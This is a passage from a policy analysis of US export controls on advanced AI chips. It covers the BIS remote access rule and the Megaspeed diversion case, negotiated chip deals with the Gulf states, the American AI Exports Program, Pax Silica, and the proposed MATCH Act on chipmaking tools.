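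It is less clear how to count several customers. Morrison Foerster describes a total for "companies" from the restricted countries, while Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to computing power supplied to "an entity". If the limit applies to the combined total, two unrelated Chinese companies renting 500 H100s each would put a data centre over it. A cautious operator would add customers together until BIS clarifies the point.

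A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Chips spread across operators are poorly suited to training one large model, but they could still run models for many users.

The duty to get a licence can arise at three points:

1. **Before delivery.** A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that exceeds the threshold. In American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking.
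2. **After a change of use.** An operator that bought chips for German customers needs a licence before using them to supply a Chinese company above the threshold. This applies even if the operator bought the chips second-hand.
3. **For existing services.** A data centre that was already above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

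BIS will review applications case by case, with no presumption of denial. The requirement applies to foreign-made servers that contain American chips, however small the chips' share of the server's value.

The rule exempts computing power for "commercial recommender systems", which choose what shoppers or social media users see. BIS considers these systems less dangerous, but they can run on the same chips as a language model, so an operator that relies on the exemption must know what its customer is running. Many cloud companies prefer not to monitor this.

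The licence requirements depend on who runs the data centre and where:

| Operator and site | Bringing in B300s | Supplying a Chinese company with more than 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian or Japanese company in Johor | Licence | Licence |
| American company in Johor | No licence, but monthly reports by the exporter | Licence |
| German company in Frankfurt | No licence | Licence |
| American company in Texas | No export | No licence |

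The requirement also affects treaty allies. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent was using advanced Nvidia chips in Osaka through Datasection, a Japanese data centre company. Japan is not one of the five countries, but a Japanese operator with such a Chinese customer now needs US permission to keep serving it above the threshold.

### Why renting had been lawful

BIS had long treated an export as the movement of a machine, software or technical information. In 2014 it confirmed its 2009 view that renting out computing power was not an export. Similarly, it held that no export took place if foreign customers could use software on American servers but not download it.

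This made sense when cloud computing mostly meant renting small amounts of ordinary capacity. It became awkward after October 2022, because a Chinese company could train a model in Malaysia on the same chips that BIS would not let it import.

In May 2025, however, BIS warned that cloud companies might need a licence if they knew a customer would train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Renting out computing power for ordinary commercial use still appeared lawful, but providers had reason to be careful with customers that worked for the Chinese military.

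The new rule also makes claims about whether earlier data centre projects with Chinese customers complied with the law. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "contestable". If BIS acts on them, operators could face penalties for services they had considered legal.

BIS still has not declared that renting out a chip is itself an export. It requires a licence to export or transfer the chip, or to change its use. Stan (2026), in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, reports that Chinese companies can continue to rent capacity in American data centres. This is probably because the chips they rent never leave the United States.

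That exception is hard to reconcile with the rule's purpose. A model trained in Texas is as useful to the Chinese military as one trained in Johor. American authorities can more easily inspect or close a data centre in Texas, but they first have to know what the customer is doing there.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would give BIS clearer authority over remote access to controlled chips. It would add "remote access" to the activities that BIS can control under the Export Control Reform Act, alongside exports, reexports and transfers. BIS could then regulate a foreign customer's use of a controlled chip without having to show that there was an export or a change of use.

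The bill would not itself require anyone to get a licence. BIS would still have to write rules, and it could set thresholds or exempt whole countries. But those rules could cover chips in the United States, and a later administration would find it harder to argue that BIS had no power over chip rentals. The bill is not one of the three chip measures that Techkoll reported were in the negotiated defence bill in December.

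### Megaspeed

Much of the debate about the rule has concerned Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that American officials were already considering restrictions on remote access, so the case did not start that work. But new reports about the company appeared about a week before BIS released the rule and may have affected its timing. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

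The central allegation is that Megaspeed used subsidiaries in the region to pass more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). That is about three times the licensed Hopper sales to China that Nvidia reported for its third quarter. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, but that figure covers all the chips in those deals, only some of which may have gone to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections.

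Investigators have disclosed much less than this. Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry that the FBI had requested. They found unused server racks with the GPUs missing, which suggests that nobody had installed the chips there. On this evidence, the chips could be in China, in another Southeast Asian data centre or in storage.

The chips' location matters because sending them to China without a licence would have been illegal, while keeping them in Malaysia or Indonesia and renting them to Chinese companies would generally have been allowed before November 2026, if Megaspeed was not itself Chinese under the headquarters test. A total for chips that "went to Chinese companies" could include both chips sent to China and chips rented from abroad.

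Megaspeed's ownership therefore matters too. If its ultimate parent was in China, Nvidia would have needed licences even for chips that never left Southeast Asia. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Megaspeed had split off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming business, in 2023. Nvidia said at the time that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. The split from 7Road does not by itself establish that Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China.

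The case also shows that governments can fail to share information. Singapore is investigating whether buyers made false declarations when they bought servers, and the United States is investigating separately. Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help despite repeated requests, particularly in a related matter involving the American server supplier Super Micro, according to *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026). Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November that it was checking with customs officials whether anyone had re-exported chips.

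The New York Times reported a simpler case of remote access, in which a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian group YTL (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). If the report is accurate, a customs search or a location check would have found the chips where they were supposed to be, and only a rule about customers could have stopped Alibaba from using them.

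### How the five countries responded

None of the five governments can exempt its companies from the rule, because the American licence requirement applies to whoever supplies or transfers the chips. The governments have mostly responded by trying to keep supplies coming.

On the day BIS released the rule, a Singapore government spokesperson said the government did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. The next day Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, said Singapore would work to keep "trusted access" for legitimate businesses. She pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had continued to set up operations in the country.

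Thailand's response was the most accommodating. Kirida Bhaopichitr, its vice minister for commerce, said the government was prepared for the rule and would look more closely at data centres, because Thailand did not want to become a transit point for chips going to China. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect investment. Brazil does not appear to have responded prominently in public by early December.

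Malaysia has the most at stake. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Investment in data centres and cloud computing reached 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026 alone. On 18 November, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply. He also asked Washington to explain the licensing process and the restrictions on serving third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The government planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once it had official instructions, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

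By December the government had become more critical. Johari asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, because Malaysian authorities lacked proper records of the customers. "How do they expect us to enforce", he asked parliament, as quoted in The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia has required a permit to re-export American AI chips since July 2025, but officials will struggle to enforce this if they don't know who has the chips. Licence applications and monthly reports will now give Washington much of the information Malaysia lacks.

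Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The shipment requirement does almost the reverse, exempting American firms and applying to everyone else. Anwar cannot make Nvidia supply Chinese investors, even if he keeps Malaysia open to them.

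Projects planned around Chinese demand are most at risk. Investors and lenders have begun to reassess them, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026). A data centre relies on its tenants' rent to repay its loans, so a licence may come too late for a lender who has to decide now. Some operators are waiting for more detail. Serene Nah, who runs the American company Digital Realty's Asia-Pacific business, stressed that the measure was "still an interim rule".

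### Beijing and the Shenzhen summit

China's foreign ministry promised "necessary measures" on 17 November and said the rule went against what the two governments had agreed. Stan, citing Bloomberg, describes an unwritten bargain behind the trade truce, in which Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep critical minerals flowing. American officials complained that shipments of rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly.

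China had suspended its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States after an earlier meeting between Xi and Trump. The suspension was due to end on 27 November, so China could retaliate simply by letting the ban resume.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), they were friendly in public but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The Chinese account of the meeting included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability", but China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter.

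Beijing had reasons to be restrained. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that Chinese officials blamed divisions inside the administration for the new restrictions and saw Trump as their best option. Retaliation could strengthen the officials who wanted the rule. Xi's team had another chance to negotiate before the G20 summit in Miami in December, and the trade truce was due to come up for extension on 10 January.

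The summit did not suspend the rule, but the negotiations add to the uncertainty for operators in Southeast Asia. Those already above the computing threshold must get licences by mid-February, while the two governments are still negotiating and export controls have already been part of a bargain between them.

### The diversion argument and the objections

The case for licensing shipments to the five countries is that checks after delivery have not worked well enough. If a new company in Jakarta can order thousands of chips without a licence, American officials may learn of the sale only after the chips have disappeared. A licence application lets them ask who owns the buyer, whether the data centre exists and who will use it. In Megaspeed's case, an inspection before delivery might have shown that the racks were not ready for the chips.

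But a buyer willing to deceive Nvidia may also deceive BIS. The benefit depends on officials checking what applicants tell them, and BIS has few people to do that abroad. CNAS reported in 2025 that a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. The rule adds applications from five countries and from data centres around the world. If BIS lacks the staff to investigate them, it will have to approve many on trust or leave legitimate buyers waiting.

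BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in its control system. These threats give governments a reason to cooperate, but Malaysia would still lack the customer records it needs. The United States would probably help more by sharing information, which Singapore's complaint suggests it has not always done.

The choice of countries is also hard to assess. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS did not publish its evidence for each country. Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia all feature in the Megaspeed investigations, but there is less public evidence against Thailand and Brazil. BIS may have intelligence it cannot release, but without even a general explanation, these countries do not know what they would have to change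 to get off the list. Smugglers can also move to a country that is not on the list.

The remote access requirement has a sounder basis because it does not depend on guessing which country smugglers will use. It applies the same threshold in Frankfurt, Osaka and Johor, and it covers remote use, which location checks cannot detect. Its main weakness is that operators must identify the real customer, who may rent through a reseller or a newly created company.

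The exemption for American companies is partly defensible on security grounds, because the US government can fine them, demand their records and prosecute their managers more easily than it can with foreign companies. But the rule exempts a new American start-up with no record of compliance, while requiring an established Singaporean or Japanese operator with a good record to get a licence. BIS could have reduced this problem by exempting any company that passed a security review.

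American cloud companies also gain from the exception for data centres in the United States. If a Malaysian operator cannot get a licence to keep serving a large Chinese customer, an American competitor with spare capacity in Texas can take over the contract without a licence.

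## Access by negotiation in the Gulf and through export programmes

Malaysia and the other four countries now need the kind of permission that the Gulf states have needed since 2023. The Gulf governments have obtained much of it by offering Washington investment, security promises and reduced ties to Chinese suppliers in return for chips. The Trump administration has also set up an export programme meant to reach many more countries, and has formed a group of friendly governments called Pax Silica.

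### Promises, licences and deliveries

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced its five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi during President Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025. The Abu Dhabi company G42 is working with Nvidia and other American firms to develop Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster at the centre of the campus, according to Hancock's *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (2026). OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the cluster. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies.

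The licences that followed were much smaller. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department cleared G42 and Humain, the Saudi government's AI company, to buy Nvidia's GB300 chips. Hancock writes that the department authorised up to 35,000 "to both", which could mean a shared total. ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), a Russian trade report citing Datacenter Dynamics, gives up to 35,000 for each company, or the equivalent in other chips. The second reading, which makes the total 70,000, is more likely. Humain had said earlier the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so its licence covered less than 6 percent of that number.

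American companies had been bringing chips into the UAE for longer. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there and a licence for the equivalent of 60,400 more. The A100 was Nvidia's leading chip in 2020.

The UAE's position improved in July 2026. Until then it was in Country Group D:4, like Saudi Arabia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved it to A:5, a favoured group that includes many close American allies. But the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains in *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* that BIS kept the old licence requirement for AI chips and exempted only certain recipients:

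- UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces.
- G42 and Core42, a related company.
- American companies and their subsidiaries in the country. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, names Amazon, Apple and xAI among them.

Other Emirati companies still need a licence. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts before then, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. The July rule did not cover Saudi Arabia.

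Deliveries are harder to establish. G42 said in January 2026 that it expected its first advanced chips within months. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the first two buildings of the Abu Dhabi campus were complete by 8 December, with room for 200 megawatts of computing, 4 percent of the planned total. Neither G42 nor the Commerce Department appears to have published a count of the chips inside.

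A project that Humain announced with Nvidia in October gives a rough estimate of how many GPUs the buildings could hold. It calls for about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts, or about 3.1 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, 200 megawatts would run about 64,000 GPUs, nearly twice as many as G42's 2025 licence allowed. To fill the buildings, the developers would therefore need the July exemption or chips that American companies bring in.

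Qatar has the largest official figure for authorised chips. In November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for the country through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). If Qatar bought all 300,000 and each was as powerful as Nvidia's B300, their combined TPP would be about 16 billion, some 20 times the ordinary allowance for a middle-group country under the AI Diffusion Rule. However, *Qatar's 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a review of the deal by the software company iFynx, found no confirmed sale by 7 December.

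| | Announced | Authorised | Known progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Five-gigawatt campus, including one gigawatt for Stargate UAE | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 in November 2025; no licence needed for approved recipients since July 2026 | Buildings for the first 200 megawatts complete |
| Saudi Arabia | 600,000 Nvidia chips for Humain; a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's xAI | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain in November 2025 | First phase of a 27,000-GPU project due to start in the fourth quarter |
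| Qatar | 300,000 chips through 2028 | Up to 100,000 for the national company QAI and 200,000 for American-run data centres | No confirmed sale |

### What the Gulf states offered

The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and Saudi Arabia nearly $1 trillion. The U.S. Department of Commerce links Qatar's chip deal to an economic partnership from May 2025 worth at least $1.2 trillion, including direct investment. That is more than five times Qatar's annual economic output, so the figure is probably largely aspirational.

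In May 2025 the UAE agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. If it does, at least half of the combined capacity will be in the United States. The Diffusion Rule's quotas for American cloud companies aimed at a similar balance.

The security terms are less clear because the Commerce Department has not published the detailed rules. It says that Qatar, like other buyers in the region, must meet "rigorous" requirements on physical access, remote access and checks on customers, and that BIS will monitor compliance. But an outsider can't tell, for example, whether QAI may rent a small number of chips to a Chinese company. A rental above 12 million TPP would require a licence anyway under the November 2026 rule on remote access.

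G42 made its main concession on China before any of these agreements. It had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese companies, which worried American officials. According to ServerNews, G42 agreed with Washington to end its dealings with China while preparing a deal with Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. American officials still worried that chips or computing power would reach China indirectly. Humain's chief executive said in 2025 that the company would not buy from Huawei.

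American companies are to run much of the capacity. They would receive two-thirds of Qatar's chips and, under the preliminary agreement Reuters described, four-fifths of the UAE's. This gives Washington more control over who uses the chips and gives American cloud companies most of the business.

The UAE also had military help to offer. Freifeld reports that in the July rule, BIS credited it with "a key role advancing U.S. interests" during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. BIS also mentioned trade and investment. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, adds that BIS cited the country's status as a "Major Defense Partner" and its commitments to protect American technology. Of these reasons, only the commitments to protect technology have much to do with whether Chinese entities might obtain a chip in Abu Dhabi.

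### The American AI Exports Program

Few countries can negotiate access this way. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington points out that American officials spent a year on high-level talks with the UAE before Trump's visit, and that they could not do the same in dozens of countries at once. The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created on 23 July 2025 with Executive Order 14320, is supposed to offer a more standard route. The order directed the Commerce Department to promote complete packages of American AI technology abroad.

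The department missed its October 2025 deadline for inviting proposals. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) describes a rollout marked by delay and some confusion. The invitation finally opened on 1 April 2026, for what the department calls "pre-set" consortia. These are standing groups of companies that offer a package to a whole market without having a buyer yet. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the process:

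1. Companies form a consortium under an American "anchor member". Companies from China and other "countries of concern" may not join, even as subcontractors.
2. The consortium designs a "full-stack" package. It must cover hardware or cloud services, data systems, AI models, cybersecurity and applications, such as software for hospitals or banks.
3. The Commerce Department consults other departments and decides whether the package serves the national interest. It aims to do so within 60 days of receiving a complete proposal.
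4. American officials present the approved packages to foreign governments and companies as a menu.
5. When a buyer is interested, the consortium may get diplomatic support, faster review of its export licences and referrals to federal lenders. The department guarantees none of these, and BIS can still refuse the licence.

The department presumes that a package is American enough if at least 51 percent of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States. AI servers cannot easily meet this test because most of their processors and memory come from Taiwan and South Korea. Perhaps for this reason, the department does not automatically reject a package that falls short.

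It can also make an exception for a foreign "national champion", which may supply most of the hardware layer or the AI models, but only in a package for its own country. A French developer, for example, could provide the models in a package for France but not for Brazil.

Companies had submitted 78 applications by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). The Commerce Department named the first 33 packages on 16 November. One comes from a consortium led by Salesforce, which offers AI agents on its own cloud (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). A second phase opened on 30 November for "on-demand" proposals, in which companies seek support for a single deal and need not supply the full stack. The department has approved packages rather than buyers, and the programme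 does not appear to have led to a sale to any named country so far.

The programme has little money compared with the companies it is meant to steer. The likely lenders are the US International Development Finance Corporation, which supports private investment abroad, and the Export-Import Bank. IFP estimates that they have about $305 billion to spend over six years on everything from mines to power plants. It expects the largest American cloud companies to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone.

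This supports Winter-Levy and Tawil's criticism in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026). They want the administration to use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft, and warn against using it to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. American companies already make more than half of the investment in AI data centres outside the United States. Public money would probably make more difference where demand is uncertain or Chinese competition is strong. But demand can also be too weak, as with the one-gigawatt data centre that Microsoft and G42 planned in Kenya, which has reportedly stalled.

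IFP recommends concentrating on contested markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia. But three days after the Commerce Department announced its 33 packages, BIS began requiring licences for AI chips going to Brazil and Indonesia. The rule exempts American recipients, so it favours packages built on American-run cloud services over hardware sales. If a Brazilian company wants to own its chips, American officials may offer it a package that then needs a BIS licence.

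### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a group of governments that the State Department assembled to secure AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and software. Seven countries adopted its founding declaration in Washington in December 2025: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, the United Kingdom, Israel and Singapore. The Netherlands and the UAE attended without signing, according to Particle.news's *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains*.

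Qatar signed on to Pax Silica in January 2026, and the UAE and India have also joined. After a second summit in June, the group consisted of 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Canada and Mexico were not among them, although both are important to American industry.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its members to very little that anyone could enforce. They support joint investment, trusted data centres and action against overcapacity and dumping, without naming China, and they recognise the importance of cooperating to protect sensitive technology. They come closest to promising chips when they say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The declaration sets no quantities or deadlines and grants no exemptions from export licences.

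The group has since become somewhat more practical. In August the State Department launched a scheme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). In November ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology. Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

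There is little sign that membership of Pax Silica changes licence decisions. Singapore helped found the group and signed the San Francisco Declaration, but that same week BIS put it on the list of five countries with a high risk of diversion. G42 and Humain received their licences before Pax Silica existed, and Japan and South Korea could already import chips without a licence.

Qatar is the Pax Silica member most likely to have benefited from membership. iFynx reports that Qatar's state news agency placed the new cooperation with Washington "particularly under the Pax Silica initiative". But when the Commerce Department announced the chip deal, it stressed investment and the trade balance and did not mention Pax Silica. Membership may still have made the talks easier, since officials who meet regularly can settle security terms sooner.

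### The case for the Gulf deals

Supporters of the deals point first to the shortage of electricity for data centres in the United States. Gulf states have energy, land and capital, and their governments can approve large projects quickly. The first buildings in Abu Dhabi were ready about 19 months after the announcement. According to the Wall Street Journal report that ServerNews relays, licensing had been slower than necessary, and before July Microsoft and OpenAI had to wait months for permission to send chips to their own projects in the UAE.

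A negotiated deal also lets Washington set security terms. A German company buying chips for ordinary use in Frankfurt doesn't need a licence, so BIS can't use one to require checks on customers, as it can in Abu Dhabi. The best evidence that this works is G42, a large foreign company that broke with China because of the prospect of American chips and investment.

Competition with China is also a factor. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state behind Pax Silica, told a Hudson Institute audience that the United States must make "American-led systems" the "global default". Huawei tried to sell its AI chips to the UAE, though it could hardly have matched the American offer, since it cannot meet demand even in China. But if Washington had refused the Gulf states altogether, they would have had more reason to buy whatever Huawei could spare and to help it improve.

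Investment is harder to justify as a condition for access to chips, since it does nothing to prevent diversion. The better argument for requiring it is that foreign money can add to American computing power, which matters if the aim is to stay ahead in AI. The UAE's promise to match its data centres with equally large ones in the United States would do that, but most general promises of trade and investment would not.

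### The case against

Critics worry first about who will control so much computing power. Qatar's QAI may receive 100,000 chips. If these were only as fast as H100s, a single cluster of them running at 40 percent of peak speed would reach the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling model weights in about 29 days. Newer chips would reach it sooner.

Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE are monarchies whose citizens cannot vote out their rulers. A Gulf government could use AI to monitor its citizens, as BIS in 2022 accused China of doing. The UAE's armed forces can now buy AI chips without a licence. American operators limit the danger because they decide who may use their machines, but the host government still controls the site and its electricity, and could pressure local staff.

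Placing data centres in the Gulf also carries a military risk. ServerNews reported that Iranian drones had damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and that Iran had threatened to destroy the Stargate site. A country that moves part of its computing power abroad to save time may have to defend it there.

The main drawback for the Gulf states is that Washington can withdraw access. G42 and Core42 received a 270-day approval, although data centres take years to plan and pay for themselves, and their government made investment promises that run for a decade. BIS may have chosen the short term so that it could check G42's conduct before renewing, which is sensible for the regulator but gives lenders little certainty.

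The deals also depend on Nvidia. When its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that agreements between governments would keep the existing projects going, but that the Gulf was losing the projects' main champion. Huang returned within weeks. Gulf governments were more concerned that the turmoil would make Washington reluctant to approve further exports.

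A further objection is that Washington treats some allies worse than it treats investors. Thailand has been an American treaty ally since 1954, but its companies now need a licence for advanced chips. G42 does not need one, even though the UAE has no mutual defence treaty with the United States. But companies in Germany, Japan and most other treaty allies can import chips for ordinary use at home without any deal, which is better than any terms the Gulf states have obtained. The draft rule of March 2026 would have removed much of that advantage by applying terms like those in the Gulf to large buyers everywhere.

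Trump's business interests make the UAE decision harder to judge. ServerNews, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Trump had declared $263 million in income from selling part of a stake in the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial. Middle Eastern investors, some from the UAE, had announced plans to invest $500 million in the company for a 49 percent share. This does not show that the investment influenced the export decision, for which BIS gave other reasons. But outsiders have no good way to rule out such influence when officials negotiate access case by case and keep the detailed terms secret.

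### Renting chips in the United States

The United States could instead keep the chips at home and rent them to foreign customers. This would remove the risk of chips being smuggled out of data centres in places such as Abu Dhabi. The customer needs no export licence and can start as soon as an American data centre has room, without waiting to build its own. The operator can check who the customer is, see roughly how much computing power it uses and close the account if it breaks the rules.

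Distance is a fairly small obstacle. Abu Dhabi is about 11,000 kilometres from Virginia, so a question and its answer together take at least 110 milliseconds to travel through the cable, a delay too short to bother most users.

The law is often a bigger problem, because many governments require some data, such as health records, to stay in the country. IFP therefore also recommends data centres that American companies run on the customer's territory, as they will for two-thirds of Qatar's chips. It suggests combining them with "confidential computing", in which the hardware protects data even during processing. This can reassure a hospital that the operator is not reading its files, but it does not stop the operator from cutting off the hospital's access.

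That power benefits Washington, but it is other countries' main objection. IFP favours American-run cloud services for countries that are not close allies, though it concedes that most countries "want American technology, but not American dependency". In a dispute, a country that owned its chips could keep using them, while one that rented chips in Virginia could lose access the next day.

Renting would also do little to relieve the shortage of electricity in the United States, one of the main reasons for building in the Gulf. It would not give the Gulf governments the role they want, either. The UAE hopes to sell computing power to other countries as its income from oil declines, which it cannot do as a customer of a data centre in Virginia. Its promise to finance American data centres allows it to own part of one, but the chips would be entirely under American law.

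## American pressure on allies that make chips and chipmaking tools

Washington asks the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to give up some of their sales to China because they make products that Chinese chipmakers need. It also wants their companies to build more factories in the United States. The Gulf states, which negotiate for chips, make little that Chinese chipmakers need.

American controls on AI chips depend on allies that make chipmaking tools. A ban on selling Nvidia chips to China achieves little in the long run if Chinese factories can make similar chips on imported machines, and the United States cannot block those imports alone. If the American company Lam Research had to refuse a Chinese factory's order for etching machines but Japan's Tokyo Electron was free to fill it, Lam would lose the sale and the factory would still get its machines. The United States has no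 major supplier of lithography machines to restrict, since they come from ASML in the Netherlands and from Nikon and Canon in Japan.

China lacks EUV machines, so it makes its best chips on older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which shine light through a thin layer of water to print finer lines. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 and probably have more than 300 in use. Huawei's Ascend chips are made on such machines.

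### The Dutch and Japanese rules

The Dutch government blocked the first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, under heavy American pressure. The United States restricted other tools before its allies did. Its October 2022 rules stopped American companies and citizens from supplying or servicing advanced Chinese chip factories, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could continue to do so. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published its text.

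Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment on 23 July 2023, including machines for lithography, etching, deposition and cleaning. The rule does not name China, but it gives exporters a simpler procedure for 42 friendly countries and territories, which do not include China. The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September. It covered ASML's better immersion machines, from the NXT:2000i upwards, and some deposition equipment.

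That left out two slightly older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which can also help to make advanced chips. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over such machines if they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced Chinese factory, so ASML needed American permission to ship these Dutch machines there. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing of both models. It added more measuring and inspection equipment to its controls in April 2025, and Japan extended its own control list in 2024 and 2025.

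BIS rewarded this alignment in December 2024. When it applied the foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made tools, it exempted exports from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan.

According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the United States usually tightens its own controls first, then gives the Dutch and Japanese a grace period. Many members of Congress now think that period should end. One argument for ending it is that the existing rules still allow a great deal of trade, because they require licences rather than ban exports, and the Dutch government judges applications case by case.

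### What the MATCH Act would require

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), known as the MATCH Act, allies would have a deadline. The bill, introduced in April, contains two kinds of control:

- **Countrywide controls.** Nobody could sell certain tools to any buyer in China or another "country of concern", apart from existing foreign-owned factories. The list includes all immersion DUV machines, however precise they are, and the tools that make the vertical connections in high-bandwidth memory (HBM).
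- **Controls on particular factories.** Chinese factories that make advanced chips could not receive any item within the reach of American law, or have such items serviced. The same would apply to every factory belonging to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or a Chinese toolmaker, even if it makes simple chips for washing machines.

Beyond the named tools, the countrywide list would cover equipment that China does not make in large volumes at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Under the Senate version, a Chinese tool is comparable in quality if a leading chipmaker outside China would be just as willing to buy it.

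The definition of servicing includes repairs, software updates, training and remote advice. An ASML engineer in the Netherlands who helped SMIC fix a machine over a video call would need a licence, and officials would have to refuse it.

The timetable starts on the day the bill becomes law:

1. American officials immediately begin talks with allies that make the tools. Within 60 days, they give Congress a list of the tools and factories.
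2. After 90 days, they brief Congress on the talks and on possible incentives for allies.
3. By day 150, they must either certify that all these allies have adopted the controls or name those that have not.
4. They then impose American controls on tools from the countries they have named.

Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps". If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, allies would have until the end of May 2027, or the end of August with the extension. A statement from Rep. Goodlander's office, *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, describes the unilateral step as a response to allies that "cannot demonstrate progress" in time. The bill is stricter, because an ally making progress would get only the extension.

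The MATCH Act would cover foreign machines with any controlled American content, instead of the usual minimum of 25 percent. It would also let officials restrict essential parts instead of the finished machine. ASML would find such restrictions hard to avoid, because its subsidiary Cymer uses a San Diego site to make light sources for DUV machines.

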